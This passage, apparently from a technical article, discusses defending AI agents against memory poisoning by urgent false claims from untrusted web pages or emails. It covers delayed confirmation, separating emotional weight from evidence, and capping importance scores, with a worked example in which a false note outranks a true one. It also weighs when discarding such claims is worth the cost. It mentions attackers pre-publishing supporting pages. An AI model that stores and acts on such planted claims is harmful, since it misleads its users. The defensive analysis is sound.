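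A system could keep urgent claims from untrusted sources out of ordinary searches for a day, then look for independent confirmation and delete any claim it couldn't confirm. The check is necessary because the model doesn't reassess the claims during the wait, so the delay alone would achieve nothing. An attacker could publish several supporting pages in advance, so the confirmation should come from a source that outsiders can't easily edit.

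**Separating emotion from evidence.** A system could store how upsetting an event is in one field and how strong the evidence for it is in another. The emotional field would affect tone, so that the assistant is tactful with a user whose holiday has gone wrong. Only the evidence field would affect factual decisions. *PsychoAgent* already keeps facts and emotional interpretations in separate stores.

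The separation would help little if a dramatic account raised both scores. To reduce that risk, one model could restate the claim neutrally and another could rate the evidence using only the restatement and the source. But restating a false claim neutrally does not correct it, so this can only remove whatever advantage the drama gave it.

Software could also cap the importance score of untrusted content, however urgent it sounds. In the earlier retrieval example, a false note rated 9 for importance scored 2.20 in total and ranked above a true note at 1.95. If the system capped the false note's importance at 5 while other memories still ranged from 1 to 9, its total would fall to 1.70 and the true note would rank higher.

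However, the cap has to apply after rescaling. If it applied before and no other memory had a rating above 5, rescaling would turn the capped 5 back into a full score of 1, and both notes would score 2.20. A cap would do nothing in systems that don't use importance scores.

### Real emergencies

An agent that plays down alarming content could miss a warning its user urgently needs, because such content is sometimes true. For example, a product recall, an evacuation order or a bank's fraud warning may first reach the agent through a page or email it has no reason to trust.

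Whether that is worth the risk depends on how common false alarms are and what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an urgent claim from a certain kind of source is false, H the harm from storing a false one, and L the loss from discarding a true one. Discarding such claims makes sense only if:

pH > (1 − p)L

If one in 20 of a source's claims is false, discarding them all is worthwhile only if storing a false claim does more than 19 times as much harm as losing a true one. Discarding may be the better choice for an anonymous forum, but probably not for a local news site.

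A better design would avoid the choice by separating what the agent attends to from what it believes. The agent could tell the user straight away that a web page reports the airline's collapse, name the page and start checking, without storing the collapse as a fact. This works less well when the agent is running overnight and nobody is there to read the alert. It could then take only steps that are easy to undo, such as reserving a refundable seat with another airline while keeping the original ticket.
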